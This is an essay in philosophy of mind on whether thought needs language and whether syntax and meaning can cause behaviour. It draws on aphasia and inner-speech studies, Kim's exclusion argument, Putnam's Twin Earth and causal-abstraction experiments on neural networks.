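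Murphy thinks that Frankish could have said this without positing two levels of mind. He complains that Frankish never explains how the upper level arises from the lower one, or how a creature with only a basic mind could acquire the other. *Evolving the Linguistic Mind* addresses the question of origins by proposing that early humans began to talk to themselves and regulated this private speech with skills they had developed for arguing in public. Murphy also points out that people can consciously feel less confident of something as they hear evidence against it, and more confident when they think of a reply, whereas Frankish thinks that degrees of confidence are never immediately conscious. This is a good objection to such a neat division, but it doesn't count against the more modest conclusion of Frankish's earlier paper, *Natural language and virtual belief*, that language has "at least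 a limited cognitive role" in beliefs that people form actively.

### People who have lost their language

The linguist Noam Chomsky also thinks that people use language to reason. The New York Times (2024) quotes his prediction that a severe deficit of language will bring a severe deficit of thought. This prediction can be tested in people who have severe aphasia after a stroke. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and people with a severe form may be unable to produce or understand a sentence.

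*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews what people can still do when brain damage has impaired their language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men with severe grammatical difficulties after damage to the left side of the brain. The men did as well as people without brain damage on a range of arithmetic problems, including ones with brackets, where the answer depends on how the parts are grouped. A later study found that one of the three could also do algebra. Other patients could plan, reason about causes, find their way around, and work out what somebody else believed. The researchers in these studies checked that the patients had trouble with words and grammar, not just with hearing or moving their mouths.

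One person who reasons well without language is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires it, as long as the language has really gone. A follower of Chomsky might say that the stroke only cut off an inner language from speech and hearing. But the only evidence for this inner language would be the patient's ability to reason, which is what it was supposed to explain. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a rejoinder to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, but that sort of argument can't explain how the three men did arithmetic.

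Sellars's followers have a better reply, since their claim is about acquiring a language, and the three men acquired theirs long before they lost it. The relevant evidence comes from deaf children with hearing parents who don't know a sign language. These children may go for years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build up detailed knowledge of the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, emphasise that such children have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with tasks about what other people think. Both reports could be right, and together they suggest that a child without language has propositional thoughts but is at a disadvantage, probably in part because other people can't tell her things.

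Someone influenced by Sellars could insist that these children don't have propositional thoughts in the full sense, because they can't give or ask for reasons. But if a child can do the mathematics without being able to explain any of it, that seems to be a claim about what to call her thinking. Talking is the only thing it predicts she will fail to do.

### What brain scans show

Fedorenko and colleagues also rely on brain scans of healthy people. Certain areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to made-up ones such as "blunker". They respond whether a person is reading, listening, speaking or writing, so they seem to deal with language itself. When people do arithmetic or logic, read computer code, or think about what somebody else is thinking, these areas are largely inactive and other areas become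 active instead.

In 2021 Anna Ivanova and her colleagues found that the language areas also respond when people answer questions about the meaning of pictured events, though less than they do to descriptions of the same events in words. But people with aphasia did as well as anyone else on a task of this kind. The healthy participants may have been describing the pictures to themselves unnecessarily, or the words may have given them some help that the patients managed without. The scans can't distinguish these possibilities, because they show only that the areas were active.

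Lupyan and colleagues object that language may still affect thinking when the brain's language areas are quiet. Vision has its own areas in the brain, but hearing a word can make people see an object that would otherwise have been invisible to them. They also point out that people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and that people who never learned number words struggle to keep track of exact numbers of things, even when everybody around them can count. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that a person can use the numeral "9" without using the language areas. That seems right for an adult doing sums, but she may have needed the word "nine" to learn what the numeral meant. However, symbols can sometimes help without any language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes chimpanzees trained with tokens, but not with language, that could judge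 whether two relations were alike as well as a language-trained chimpanzee could.

Lupyan and colleagues also cite people with aphasia who do badly on nonverbal reasoning tests, or who have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a stroke often damages neighbouring parts of the brain, so the same person may lose language and some ability to reason without one loss having caused the other. The patients who reason well are more informative about whether reasoning is possible without language, but they don't show that people who have language make no use of it when they reason.

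### Language that suits its speakers

The title of Fedorenko and colleagues' paper also claims that language is mainly for communication. Part of the case is that languages are easy to use. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between words that depend on each other add up to 13, counting neighbours as one word apart. If English put verbs after their objects but kept its prepositions where they are, the total would be 22. In a study of 37 languages, real sentences had shorter distances than the same sentences with their words in random order. But short distances could also make a sentence easier to say silently to oneself, so this is not strong evidence that language is for communicating with others.

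Ambiguity is better evidence that language is not for thinking. If it were, Fedorenko and colleagues argue, we would not expect it to be ambiguous, since thoughts don't seem to be. A speaker can use "bank" for two things because her listener can usually tell which one she means. But if Mary silently says "I must go to the bank", she already knows whether she means the river. This also suggests that even when somebody does think in English, the words are not the whole of the thought, as Fodor would have predicted.

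Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, thinks that language could be useful for thinking because it leaves so much out, even if it isn't necessary for thinking. "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits as text, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft would take up about 12 million. Most of the extra detail doesn't help you work out what to do next. Rothschild's main evidence is that language models can reason about a wide range of subjects, and that he finds no comparable ability in AI systems without extensive training on language.

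He acknowledges that these models train on far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, and that they learn a great deal about the world as well as the language. So their success might come more from the information than from the form it comes in. He also points out that people probably learn to think about objects and causes without words. His view is compatible with everything the patients can do, since it implies only that some of their reasoning should have been easier before the stroke.

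### Stopping the inner voice

Experimenters can make it hard for a healthy person to talk to herself, though they can't remove her language. In a technique called articulatory suppression, she repeats a word such as "the" aloud while she does something else. If Mary did this on her way to the kitchen and forgot what she had come for, that would be some evidence that saying "juice, fridge" to herself normally helps.

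Psychologists have tried something similar with people switching between two tasks, such as sorting shapes by colour and by outline. Everybody is slower just after a switch. *Language as a revisable control representation in human and artificial systems* describes an experiment in which articulatory suppression increased this delay when the signal for the next task was a letter, but not when it was a whole word. This fits the idea that people turn a letter such as "C" into "colour" to remind themselves what to do, and don't need to when the word is on the screen. The result is better evidence than a general slowing would be, because the suppression was equally distracting in both conditions. The paper describes inner speech as an optional strategy for switching tasks, not a requirement.

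Articulatory suppression may not stop inner speech completely. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* explains that some researchers think inner speech involves the processes that control the mouth, while others think it involves only earlier stages of producing speech. If the second group is right, a person could repeat "the" aloud while silently saying something else. Finding no interference would then not show that people did the task without inner speech.

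Researchers can also detect inner speech in a few people who have electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports an experiment in which two of these people looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted the ones of a particular kind. Nobody told them to count in words. A program trained to recognise their inner speech decoded numbers from their brain activity, and these tended to rise as the count went on. The program decoded each number separately, so it had no bias towards a rising series. The two people were evidently counting in silent words, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would have lost count without the words.

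Some people say that they have little or no inner speech. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported low levels of it with 47 who reported high levels. The first group remembered lists of words less well and judged rhymes more slowly and less accurately. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a commentary on the study, accepts these results but disputes Nedergaard and Lupyan's conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all. People who report none might be talking to themselves without noticing, or might disagree with others about what counts as inner speech.

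The two groups did not differ in how well they switched between tasks. This can be reconciled with the experiments on articulatory suppression, because people who seldom talk to themselves have had all their lives to find other ways of remembering what to do next, while someone who usually relies on silently saying "colour" and suddenly can't has had only a few minutes. Inner speech could therefore help to cause what one person does, even if someone else does the same thing just as well without it.

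## Whether a syntactic property can be a cause

If Mary silently says "juice, fridge" and walks to the kitchen, the words may have helped cause her walk. Fodor would say the same of sentences in Mentalese. But a physiologist who knew the state of every neuron could in principle explain the whole walk without mentioning a sentence in any language. The refrigerator machine raises the same difficulty. Its transistors pass or block current depending on the voltages they receive, and this explains every turn of its motors. If the transistors are enough to explain what the machine does, it is hard to see what the form of K(3(M), 7) contributes.

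### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument about mental causes, which he set out at length in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). The argument applies equally well to syntactic properties, as when somebody says that a machine moved its arm because it was storing a sentence, P.

1. The state of the machine's circuits just beforehand was a sufficient physical cause of the movement.
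2. Storing P is not the same property as being in any particular physical state, because machines with very different circuits could store P.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that happens at the same time also causes it, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two snipers shoot a man at the same instant.
4. The machine's storing P and the state of its circuits are not independent in that way.
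5. Therefore the machine's storing P did not cause the movement.

Fodor can't avoid the problem by saying that storing P is identical to a particular physical state, because he argued that creatures with different brains could share a psychology. The comparison with snipers who shoot the same man doesn't help him either. One sniper could have missed and the man would still have died, but a machine can't store P unless its circuits are in some state that stores it. The premise to question is that an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause.

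### Three switches

Suppose the machine's memory consists of three switches, and it stores P whenever at least two of them are up. (Engineers use arrangements like this so that one faulty part doesn't corrupt the memory.) Of the eight possible states of the switches, the four that store P are UUU, UUD, UDU and DUU, where U means up and D means down. The machine's arm moves in those four states and no others.

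James Woodward's account of causation suggests how to find out what made the arm move. Millière and Buckner (2024) summarise it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* as the view that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables stay fixed. Suppose the machine was in UUD when its arm moved. The arm would still have moved if we had switched the machine to UUU, UDU or DUU, but not if we had switched it to any state that doesn't store P. So if we learn only that the machine was not in UUD, we can't tell whether the arm moved, because it moves in three of the other seven states. If we learn that the machine was not storing P, we know that the arm stayed still.

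In 1992 Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning roughly that it should include what made the difference and leave out what didn't. In his example, a pigeon that had learned to peck at red things pecked at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so it pecked because the triangle was red. Being scarlet was sufficient, but the exact shade didn't matter. Similarly, UUD was sufficient for the arm to move, but it didn't matter that the third switch was the one down. By this standard, storing P is a better candidate for the cause than the exact physical state, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion.

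Woodward's definition creates a difficulty for this reply. Nobody can change whether the machine stores P while leaving all three switches where they are. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that if an experimenter has to hold everything else fixed, properties such as storing P never pass the test. Woodward answered that the requirement applies to causes that could vary independently, not to the physical states that a property consists in. This seems right, because otherwise nobody could test whether a room's temperature affects a thermostat. Changing the temperature means changing how the air molecules move.

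Kim would probably reply that the example confuses causing something with making a difference to it. He thought causes produce their effects. When the arm moved, current flowed because the first two switches were up, and storing P didn't move any extra electrons. On this view, we can use proportionality to choose a description for predicting the arm's movement, but that only shows which explanations are useful.

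This answer excludes many ordinary causes, which don't push anything. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000 that nerves make muscles contract partly by removing an obstacle. The nerve's signal leads to a release of calcium, which shifts a protein that had been stopping the muscle's filaments from pulling on each other. If only pushing counts as causing, then strictly speaking Mary's nerves didn't make her leg muscles contract, but Kim's argument wasn't supposed to rule out that sort of cause.

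Kim also offered a more accommodating view, on which a property like storing P could be reduced to a physical property separately for each kind of system. In the machine, it would be the property of having at least two switches up, which is a physical property with its own effects. In Mary, it would be some property of her neurons. But no single property would be common to both, just as "jade" turned out to name two different minerals.

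Fodor could accept part of this, since it allows the form of a sentence in Mary's head to cause her to walk, because that form is a physical arrangement. But he would have to give up the idea that psychology has its own laws, which hold for any creature with the right sentences in its head, whatever it is made of. The example of the switches shows that a physical state can be sufficient for an effect without ruling out a cause that leaves out some of the physical details, but it doesn't settle whether there are such laws.

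The proportional cause of Mary's walk may not be a sentence. If she would have gone to the refrigerator for milk as readily as for juice, the proportional cause is less specific than a belief about juice, such as her being in any of the many states that would have sent her there. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is an exact answer to which sentences caused an action, and proportionality might make matters worse for Fodor by favouring a cause that isn't a sentence at all. Whether it does depends on how her brain works, and Kim's argument doesn't bear on that.

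### A program in every rock

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle rejected what has so far been a natural assumption, that the machine either stores P or doesn't, whatever anybody thinks about it. He observed that a carburettor can be brass or steel but has to produce certain physical effects. A computer, by contrast, is defined only in terms of ones and zeros, which people can assign to anything. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

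Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. If so, a neuroscientist could never discover sentences in Mary's head, and Searle therefore concluded that the language-of-thought hypothesis is incoherent. He also concluded that syntax has no causal powers, because an observer's way of reading a brain adds nothing to what the brain can do.

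Hilary Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) reconstructs and criticises in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock's surroundings constantly affect it, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its states during those seven minutes s1 to s7. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A and B. If we label s1, s3, s5 and s7 "A", and s2, s4 and s6 "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. The same method works for any program that takes no input, so every rock seems to run all of them.

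Chalmers answers that running a program involves more than going through the right states once. Whenever the system was in a state labelled "A", it would have to go to one labelled "B", however it had reached "A". If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have cooled and entered a state that Putnam never labelled. A program also normally includes instructions for situations that don't arise on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those instructions.

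If an engineer reverses the refrigerator machine's belief, so that it reads K(7, 3(M)), the machine stands still. Anybody could label seven moments in a rock's morning as the stages of getting some juice, but the engineer couldn't do anything to the rock that would count as reversing the belief, because the labels only describe what happened.

Chalmers himself showed that this requirement is too weak. Suppose a system contains a clock that reliably runs through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. With enough labels, one can read the system as running any program without input, and the labels will also be correct for what it would have done from other starting points. The requirement is nearly as weak for programs with input. Suppose a device prints 0 whatever number it receives, and also has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs. By the same standard, it runs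 a program that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless of the result.

Chalmers therefore added that the states of a program have parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. These regions must be able to vary independently, and each must affect the others as the program specifies. Very few systems meet this condition for a complicated program. The condition suits Fodor's theory well, since a Mentalese sentence is supposed to have parts that a process can respond to.

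In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a more modest claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the trace of a program, meaning the sequence of states from one particular run. His target was the idea that mental states are states of a computer program. Someone interested in consciousness might well find it odd that what a system feels now should depend on states it never enters. But whether the order of the symbols caused the machine to open the refrigerator depends on what would have happened if the order had been different, and a trace doesn't show that.

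Searle would still say that the machine's states are symbols only because somebody assigns them a role. That is true of the labels, since nothing about the mark 7 makes it the numeral seven. But the machine opens the refrigerator when the marks are in one order and stands still when they are in the other, and this does not depend on an observer, just as a carburettor's effect on petrol does not. If "syntax" means this kind of organisation, people can discover it.

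Part of the objection remains, because a system can have more than one such organisation. According to Shagrir, the available theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex programs at the same time. A simple example is a component with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as "true", the component computes "and". If we count medium as "true" as well, it computes "or". Both descriptions hold for every possible combination of inputs, including those the component doesn't actually receive.

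This ambiguity matters less when we know what the component is connected to. If its output goes to a motor that starts only at a high voltage, the motor starts when both inputs are high, and the difference between low and medium has no effect on it. The "and" description then captures what makes the motor start. With a more sensitive motor, the "or" description would.

### When two tokens are the same symbol

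The refrigerator machine treats the 7s in its desire box and belief box as the same symbol because they have the same shape. It is much less clear what makes two events in Mary's brain tokens of the same Mentalese word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no current defenders of the obvious answer, which is that the events are of the same neural type. The main objection is that this would prevent creatures with different brains from sharing a word. There must still be some physical feature in Mary's brain that lets the matching process treat two tokens alike, but a different feature could do this in other brains.

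The most popular view is that tokens belong to the same type if they play the same role in thinking. This works well for a few logical words. A symbol for "and" could be one that lets a thinker infer P and infer Q from P&Q, and infer P&Q from P and Q. It is harder to say which inferences are essential to SOFA. From the thought that something is a sofa, Mary may infer that she can sit on it, that it was expensive, or that the cat has probably been on it.

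Susan Schneider avoids choosing among the aspects of a symbol's role by counting all of them. But no two people reason about sofas in exactly the same way, so on her view Mary and her housemate would never share the word SOFA. Aydede has objected that two people should be able to share a belief, and that psychologists should be able to give the same explanation for what they both do. Schneider has replied to both objections, but the problem shows how much Fodor's theory leaves open. A general law about what people do when they have a certain sentence in their heads is of little use if no two people have the same sentence.

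Others think meaning helps determine which symbol a token is, so that two tokens are both tokens of CAT partly because both stand for cats. Meaning can't be all that matters, because two symbols for the same man, such as THE NEW NEIGHBOUR and MR JONES, can have different effects. Including meaning also creates a problem for Fodor's explanation of rational thought, which relied on processes that respond to the form of symbols and not to their meaning. If a symbol's identity depends partly on its meaning, the symbols in that explanation are no longer purely formal.

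Defining symbols by their role creates a different problem, because it can make explanations of behaviour empty. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. If a token of P is by definition something that makes the machine move its arm, saying that the arm moved because the machine had a token of P is just as empty. Schneider's version seems especially open to this objection, since a symbol's total role includes everything it leads the thinker to do.

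One solution is to define the symbol without mentioning the effect in question. Suppose that a camera sets the machine's three switches and that a lamp lights up when at least two of them are up. If we define storing P in terms of the camera and the lamp, we still have to find out whether storing P also moves the arm. The camera might also set a separate memory that controls the arm, in which case the lamp and the arm would always agree even though the switches had no effect on the arm. Flipping two of the switches would show whether they control the arm.

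Even if somebody includes all the effects in the definition, there may be nothing that satisfies it. It is not trivial that one state causes Mary to go to the refrigerator, say yes when somebody asks about juice, and leave juice off her shopping list, even if it may be trivial that a state with all the effects of the belief that there is juice would cause her to do these things. The importance of order isn't trivial either. We could define JOHN, LOVES and MARY by their roles and still not know whether rearranging them would change what a person does.

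### Putting a state from one run into another

Researchers can change the activity inside an artificial network and see how its behaviour changes. Training a separate program to read a symbol from the network's activity isn't enough to show that the symbol affects behaviour, because the network might contain the information without using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond used the word for anything.

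Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a better test, which starts from a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The correct answer is "yes" for a pair of matching stars and a pair of matching circles, and also for two pairs that each consist of different objects.

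An obvious algorithm for this task first works out whether each of the two pairs matches, then checks whether the two answers agree. A network that gives correct answers might use this algorithm or a different one.

A small network adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues describe shows how the test works. Each object is coded as 0 or 1. One unit subtracts the second object from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. If the pair match, both units are at 0. If they differ, one unit is at 1 and the other at 0. Two more units do the same for the second pair. Let d1 be the total activity of the first two units and d2 the total for the other two. The remaining units compute

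|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2)

and again replace a negative result with zero. A final result of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

Suppose we give the network the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 0. The first pair match and the second don't, so d1 is 0 and d2 is 1. The result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". We then run the network on another input whose first pair is 1, 0, and record the activity of the first two units, which is 1 and 0. Next, we run the original input again, but replace the activity of those two units with the recorded values. According to the algorithm, this should change the answer about the first pair to "different", so that both pairs count as different and the output is "yes". In the network, d1 and d2 are now both 1, so the formula gives 0 − 1.98 = −1.98. The network replaces this with 0, which means "yes".

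If the first pair had been 0, 1, the recorded values would have been 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, and the answer would still have been "yes". As with the three switches, every state that stores "different" has the same effect.

Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. When every swap matches, the algorithm is what they call a causal abstraction of the network. The exact condition is that, for every permitted change i to the network,

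τ(the network run with change i) = the algorithm run with change ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. In other words, it makes no difference whether we change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm.

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the example. In 2024 Geiger and co-workers studied one that had learned the task with the pairs, and found no group of units that recorded only whether one pair matched. But when they rotated the network's vectors, so that each new number was a weighted sum of the old ones, some of the new numbers did record this. They could then swap those numbers for ones from another run, rotate the vector back and let the network continue. They found the right rotation by training, using a program that adjusted it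 until the swaps had the effects that the algorithm predicted.

This meets part of Searle's challenge, since calling something a symbol doesn't make the swaps work. However, it drops Chalmers's requirement that each part of a program's state have its own region. After a rotation, a part of the algorithm's state may be spread over every unit in a layer. Most trained networks would fail his requirement, but relaxing it brings back some of Putnam's problem.

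### Maps that fit almost anything

Geiger and colleagues show the danger with a circuit that has two intermediate parts, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair of objects match. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2, so changing D1 alone never affects the output. Yet relabelling the circuit's states can make it count as running the two-step algorithm. Under this relabelling, changing the answer about the first pair means changing D1 and also rewiring D2 so that it computes something new.

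We could rule this out by letting experimenters change only a system's states and not its wiring. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem with changes to states alone. Suppose researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, in place of a rotation. The paper proves that, on certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map matches the two so that every swap gives the predicted output. The main assumptions are that the network does the task correctly and is large enough for the algorithm to fit, that different inputs always produce different states in each layer, and that every possible output can come from some state of each layer.

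Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. They used a small network for the pairs task and left its weights at their random starting values, so it had learned nothing. With a complicated map, the results of over 80% of the swaps still matched the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the correct output is that Juana receives it. The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. Complicated maps matched it to untrained models of every size on 100% of the swaps. They also matched it, on fewer of the swaps, to fully trained models that were too small to learn the task.

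An untrained model can't be following the algorithm, so the apparent match must come from the map. The model's internal state still contains the names in scrambled form. A powerful enough map can in effect unscramble them, work out their order and find a state that happens to produce the required answer. But for another algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, even the complicated maps did no better than about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that those maps were still not powerful enough.

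Putnam's labels fitted only what the rock actually did, whereas these maps also fit what the network would do after a swap, so the maps meet the demand for counterfactuals that defeated his original argument. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's objection. They are willing to accept that the network implements the algorithm in these cases, in a minimal sense, because someone could use the map to control the output. But they don't think every implementation explains what a system does.

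In their view, a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs and then comparing the results, she should be able to do it with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. Sutter and colleagues found that their complicated maps can fail this sort of test. The swaps usually stopped working when the test sentences contained different names from those used to train the map.

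Another option is to allow only simple maps such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, these came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's improvement at the task, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify preferring simple maps, and that these sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly. Simple maps could also miss real symbols. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat a series of symbols and stored each symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. A rotation can't separate out positions stored this way.

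These experiments can still provide evidence about syntax. A claim that a network uses a symbol is weak if the same method finds the symbol in an untrained network, or if the map works only for the examples used to find it. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS provide stronger evidence. Their formula was simple and mostly worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it. Edits that ignored grammatical structure usually failed, whereas a method that could fit anything should have worked either way. By Woodward's standard, the fact that "polite" modified "tourists" was one of the causes of what the model wrote, even though no single number in the vector represented it.

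## Whether meaning has any effect if syntax does the work

Suppose the form of a sentence in Mary's head can cause her to act. She has run out of juice, so she decides to walk to the grocery. If she had decided to go to the post office, she would have walked the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to show that it is natural to think that what an intention is about helps explain what a person does.

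Suppose the refrigerator machine has a longer walk to make, and its intention box contains 5(G), where G stands for the grocery. A circuit reacts to 5(G) by starting a route that turns left. H stands for the post office, and 5(H) starts a route that turns right. We can explain why the machine turned left by the difference between G and H, without mentioning what either mark stands for. The formal rules that Fodor used to explain rational thought therefore seem to leave meaning no role in causing behaviour.

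The philosopher Fred Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the sound would have shattered the glass even if they had meant something else. Kim's exclusion argument threatened the causal role of both syntax and meaning. Dretske's example raises a worry about meaning that remains even if Kim is wrong.

We can easily imagine the same note with different words, but it is harder to see how GROCERY could have meant something else while everything in Mary's head stayed the same.

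### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, gave an example. Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound from H2O, which Putnam calls XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lived on Earth at that time, and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O, while his counterpart's applied to XYZ.

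Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men couldn't have been exact physical duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and imagined a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself on a planet where the words "elm" and "beech" had swapped meanings. By "elm", Putnam meant elms and his copy meant beeches. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

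Other philosophers extended the point from words to thoughts. Suppose Mary sets out for the grocery on Earth, and her exact duplicate on a distant planet sets out for the grocery there. Their intentions are about different shops. But their neurons are in the same states and the pavements are alike, so their legs move in the same way despite the difference in meaning.

Not everyone accepts that the duplicates' thoughts differ in meaning, but most later contributors to the debate assume they do and ask what follows for psychology.

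### Stich's psychology without meaning

Stich thought that psychologists should stop mentioning meaning, and *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011) restates his main argument. A psychological explanation should mention only properties that a person shares with any exact physical duplicate. Believing that Eisenhower played golf is not such a property, because the duplicate's belief is about a different statesman in a distant part of the universe. So a scientific psychology shouldn't explain behaviour by citing that belief.

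In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich defended the requirement about duplicates by imagining a person being secretly replaced by an exact replica. The replica would respond to everything as the original would have, so differences between them seem irrelevant to explaining behaviour. An obvious objection is that the replica can't do everything the original can. If a factory robot performs its millionth weld, a new replica making the same movements performs its first. Stich answered that "its millionth weld" combines a movement, which a theory of the robot should explain, with a fact about the robot's history, which the theory needn't explain. Similarly, he could let psychologists explain Mary's walk and leave others to add which shop she reached.

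Stich also argued that ordinary descriptions of belief are too vague for science. He thought we describe someone's belief by finding a sentence of our own that would express a similar state in us, and that how similar the state has to be depends on the conversation. His best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman who had lost much of her memory. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was dead or what an assassination was, so it is hard to say whether she believed what she said. Stich thought that young children and people from very different cultures presented similar difficulties.

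His alternative, the syntactic theory of the mind, keeps mental sentences and drops their meanings. One of its laws might be:

*If a person's belief box contains IF A THEN B, and A is then added to it, B will normally be added too.*

A and B can be sentences of any form, and the law applies whether or not they are about anything. A psychologist could therefore say that Mrs T had kept one sentence and lost many others that used to interact with it, without deciding what she believed.

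Egan (1989) replied that syntactic theories have no such advantage, and that content-based theories explain many regularities in behaviour that syntactic theories probably can't. For example, Mary hears that the grocery has juice, her housemate reads it in French, and a neighbour sees somebody come out with a carton. All three want juice, and they all go to the grocery. A content-based theory can explain this by their shared belief that the grocery has juice. If the sentences in their heads have different forms, Stich needs a separate explanation for each person. He could instead classify sentences by their role in thinking, but no two people reason in exactly the same way.

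This is a good reason for psychologists to go on using meaning in their descriptions, but it doesn't show that meaning has any effect. The three people might each go because of different marks in their heads, and "believed that the grocery had juice" might be a convenient way of grouping those marks.

### Sleeping pills and red capes

Perhaps Twin Earth concerns only one kind of meaning. Mary and her duplicate seem to have something in common when they think about "the grocery", even if they are thinking about different shops. Philosophers call this shared element narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that, on Fodor's early view, the Mentalese word WATER could stand for either H2O or XYZ but always had the same narrow content. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) defended a theory on which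 a symbol's role in thinking determines this kind of meaning. Duplicates share all such roles, so on this theory Twin Earth gives no reason to think that narrow content has no effect.

In 1990 Block himself pointed out another reason. A sleeping pill's chemistry puts the patient to sleep, and the pill's being dormitive, or tending to cause sleep, adds nothing to what the chemistry does. A bullfighter's cape is provocative because something about it, such as its colour, provokes the bull, which isn't clever enough to react to the cape's being provocative. If the meaning of GROCERY consists in its tendency to produce certain inferences and walks, then for the same reason its meaning doesn't cause them.

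Block allowed that properties like these can have other effects. The cape's provocativeness might anger an animal-welfare campaigner who realises what the cape does to the bull. A patient might fall asleep because she knows the pill is supposed to make her sleepy. But these effects require somebody to recognise the property, and nobody is reading the sentences in Mary's head.

Beebee calls this the Causal Role Problem and argues that promising answers to Kim's exclusion argument don't solve it. In the example of the three switches, if we had defined storing P as whatever moves the arm, the explanation would have been empty, and comparing it with more detailed physical causes wouldn't have changed that.

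*Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* objects that Block must also assume that once one property completely explains an effect, no other property is relevant to it. This is essentially Kim's principle, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The objection works against the claim that shape leaves nothing for meaning to explain. It works less well against the comparison with sleeping pills, because "it made him sleep because it was dormitive" would be a poor explanation even if Kim's principle were false.

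### Fodor's laws

Fodor's main reply was that meaning is causally relevant because there are psychological laws about it. For example, other things being equal, people who want something and believe that an action will get it tend to take that action. This generalisation is about what people want and believe, not the shapes of the symbols in their heads. For Fodor, a property is causally responsible for an effect if a causal law connects the two, and syntax is the mechanism that makes the psychological laws hold. Most laws outside basic physics depend on some mechanism, and glaciers still carve valleys even though the physics of ice and rock explains how they do it.

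Sleeping pills are a problem for this reply. Dormitive (sleep-inducing) pills reliably put people to sleep, but their being dormitive doesn't cause the sleep. Fodor could say that this isn't a real law because it is true by definition, whereas it is a discovery that people act on their beliefs. But a reliable connection that isn't true by definition can also fail to be causal. A storm usually follows a fall in the barometer, but the fall doesn't cause the storm. Fodor has to say which regularities are causal, and the dispute is about whether the ones about meaning are.

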